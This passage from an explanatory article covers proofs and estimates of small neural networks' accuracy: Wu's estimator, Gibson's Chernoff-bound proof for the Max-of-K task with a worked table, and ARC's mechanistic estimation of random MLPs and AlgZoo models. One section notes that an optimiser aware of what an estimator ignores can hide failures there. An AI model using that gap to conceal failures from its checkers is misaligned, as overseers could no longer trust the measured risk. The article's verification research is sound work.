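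But the estimator compares less well with ordinary testing than with the proofs. Wu measured the true value for each damaged model by running it on 10,000 random lists, which gives a standard error of at most half a percentage point, so a random test of that size is more accurate than the estimator on these models. Wu also hadn't worked out the surprise accounting, and strongly suspected that the explanation used more bits than it was allowed.

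### A bound that uses randomness and is still a proof

Wu's estimator treats quantities as independent when they are not. Alex Gibson, a co-author of the Max-of-K paper, instead used the fact that the numbers in a uniformly random list are independent of each other. A proof can rely on this because it is a property of the inputs and requires no assumption about the network.

Gibson observes that a network trained on random data may depend on something that is true of nearly all its inputs, but not every one. In 100 coin tosses, the number of heads is between 35 and 65 about 99.8% of the time. A network trained on such sequences could fail outside that range and still be very accurate. A good proof strategy for such a network would show that it works on typical inputs and that the others are rare.

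For Max-of-K, fix the max token m, the query token q and one wrong answer w. As in the cubic proof, the logit difference for w is a weighted average over the places in the list, plus a contribution from the direct path. Let C be the most that any position can add, and let

harm(t) = EVOU[t, w] − EVOU[t, m] + EU[q, w] − EU[q, m] + C

Attention weights add up to 1, so including the direct path and C in every place's harm has the same effect as adding them once at the end. The logit difference is therefore at most the attention-weighted average of the harms.

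Softmax divides the raw weights by their sum, which is positive. Leaving out this division doesn't change the sign of the result, so if rᵢ is the raw weight of place i, the wrong answer w can only win if

S = Σᵢ rᵢ × harm(tᵢ) ≥ 0

The model therefore fails when the sum S crosses zero. If the model copies the max token correctly, that token contributes a large negative term, so S reaches zero only if the other positions hold enough tokens that both attract attention and favour w.

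Without the division, each term depends only on the token in its own place. The Chernoff bound, a standard tool of probability theory, exploits this. For any positive number λ, e^(λS) is at least 1 whenever S is at least 0, and it is never negative. The average of e^(λS) over random lists is therefore at least as large as the share of lists on which S reaches zero. Since the terms are independent, the average of the product is the product of the averages:

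P(S ≥ 0) ≤ E[e^(λ r₁ harm(t₁))] × E[e^(λ r₂ harm(t₂))] × …

Each factor is an average over at most 64 tokens, so the program never goes through the lists themselves.

When the max token is fixed at m, the places in the list are not quite independent, because at least one has to hold m. Gibson therefore groups the lists by which places hold m. Within a group, the remaining places are independent draws from the numbers below m, except for the last place, which is fixed.

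The bound holds for every positive λ, but some values make it much tighter. Gibson finds a good value by gradient descent. Similarly, a poor choice of gaps in the subcubic proof weakens that proof's bound but doesn't make it false.

The last step adds up the bounds for all the wrong answers. This can count a list more than once, but it loses little if usually only one wrong answer could beat the right one. Subtracting the total from 1 and averaging over the max and query tokens, weighted by their probability, gives a lower bound on accuracy.

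A simplified example shows how the bound behaves (own calculation). Take lists of twenty with a small query token and exactly one 63, and let 62 be the wrong answer. Suppose that a 63 gets 3.44 times as much attention as a 62, that the two have equal and opposite effects on the logit difference, and that no other number matters. The answer 62 then wins only if at least four of the other eighteen places hold a 62. With λ rescaled to count copies of 62, the Chernoff bound on the share of such lists is

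e^(−3.44λ) × (62/63 + e^λ/63)¹⁸

| λ | Bound on the share of lists that fail |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5.2% |
| 2 | 0.59% |
| 2.7 | 0.33% |
| 4 | 6.9% |

The true share is 0.016%, so even the best bound in the table is about twenty times too high, but it discards only a third of a percent of the lists. The cubic proof would test eighteen 62s against a single 63, and that test would fail. The proof would then discard every list in the group that contains a 62, which is a quarter of the group.

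This approach is most useful for long lists. For each combination of max token, query token and wrong answer, the program averages over up to v tokens in each of K places, which takes roughly v⁴K steps. This saves little for lists of four, since there are only v⁴ of them and one could count the ones that fail. There are too many lists of twenty to check individually, but computing the bound takes only about five times as many steps as it does for lists of four.

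The Chernoff bound limits how many lists fail without identifying any of them, whereas the cubic proof certifies particular lists and can establish, for example, that a model gets 40, 62, 3, 0 right. The Chernoff bound also needs inputs whose parts are independent, or nearly so, which is true of integers drawn at random but not of the words of a sentence.

### Rare and chosen inputs

An estimate that presumes randomness can miss edge cases. An optimiser can also game it, because anyone who knows what the estimator ignores can hide a failure there. Gross was drawn to proofs because they avoid both problems. Filan considered treating the entries of a matrix as random, but noted that this would probably be a bad idea if someone had chosen the weights adversarially.

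The inputs can also be adversarial. Average accuracy over random lists, whether estimated or proved, doesn't protect a user who sends only lists that the model gets wrong. But the cubic program can report which lists it has certified, and a cautious operator could refuse the rest. Neither a random test nor Wu's estimate gives the operator a set of certified lists.

This advantage exists only where someone can produce a proof. Gross did not expect compact proofs with useful bounds for the large models that companies deploy. He thought they might be possible where the stakes are high enough for developers to accept large costs and change the model to suit the proof. For most large models, the practical alternative to an estimate is testing, which is also poor at finding rare failures.

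### Competing with random testing

In 2025, ARC's *Competing with sampling* set the goal of estimating a network's average output from its weights at least as accurately as random sampling does with the same amount of computation. ARC calls such estimates mechanistic. ARC expects a method that can match sampling on every network to do much better than sampling on highly structured networks.

The motive for using estimates is to measure the risk of rare catastrophes. Suppose a disaster happens only when three conditions hold together, each with a probability of one in a million. Someone who knows from the network's structure that the conditions are independent can measure the three probabilities with about three million samples in total, then multiply them to get 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating the same figure by counting disasters would take about 10¹⁸ samples.

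ARC does not want its estimator to generalise from examples. Suppose the only argument available about a network is that its average output should be 0, and the output turns out to be 1 on a hundred inputs. The estimator should then raise its estimate only by what those hundred inputs contribute to the average. This is close to the simple Max-of-K proof that runs the model on some of the lists and counts all the others as wrong. But ARC's estimator keeps its default guess for the unchecked inputs instead of assuming the worst case.

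The estimator also receives an explanation of the network, which ARC calls advice, but ARC does not require the estimator to be able to check it. Mistaken advice could push the estimate in either direction, whereas a mistaken interpretation in a Max-of-K proof can only weaken the bound. To address this, ARC proposes to have a second algorithm build up the advice while the network trains, and to judge the whole procedure by its average accuracy over many training runs.

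The clearest success so far is with untrained networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wilson Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied networks of conventional neurons with random weights. Their method tracks the means of the neurons' activity from layer to layer, along with the correlations between neurons and more complicated statistics of the same kind. They proved that, for a fixed depth and a sufficiently small error, it needs less computation than sampling by a factor equal to the network's width. In experiments with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it sometimes matched sampling's accuracy with less than a hundredth of the operations.

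The new method does even better on rare events. Sampling is nearly useless for an event much rarer than one in N, where N is the number of samples. According to ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, the new method sometimes came within 30% of the true probability for events a hundred times rarer than that, with a similar amount of computation. This partly answers the objection about rare inputs, but an estimate of how often something happens doesn't rule it out for an input someone has chosen.

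The guarantee is also weaker than that of a Max-of-K proof, which holds for any weights. Wu and colleagues proved that their error is small on average over random weights, but their theorem does not bound the error for any particular network. The method relies on random weights, and ARC expects it to need advice about which further statistics to track once training has added structure.

Trained networks have proved difficult even when tiny. The models in ARC's *AlgZoo*, from January 2026, solve tasks much like Max-of-K. One family finds the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. For a model with 10 weights, ARC derived an error rate of about 1 in 13,000 from a handful of calculations, where sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs. For a model with 32 weights, it roughly matched sampling. The next model it studied closely has 432 weights and takes ten numbers as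 input. ARC worked out what several of its neurons compute, including one that tracks a running maximum, but could not turn this into an estimate as good as sampling. In an August talk, *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, Hilton (2026) still described the target as surprisingly hard to reach.

*Returning to ARC*, a 2026 statement by ARC's executive director, describes the programme as resting on two bets. The first is that everything a network does has a good explanation, which the director considers very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network, which the director considers less than 50% likely. The director gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.
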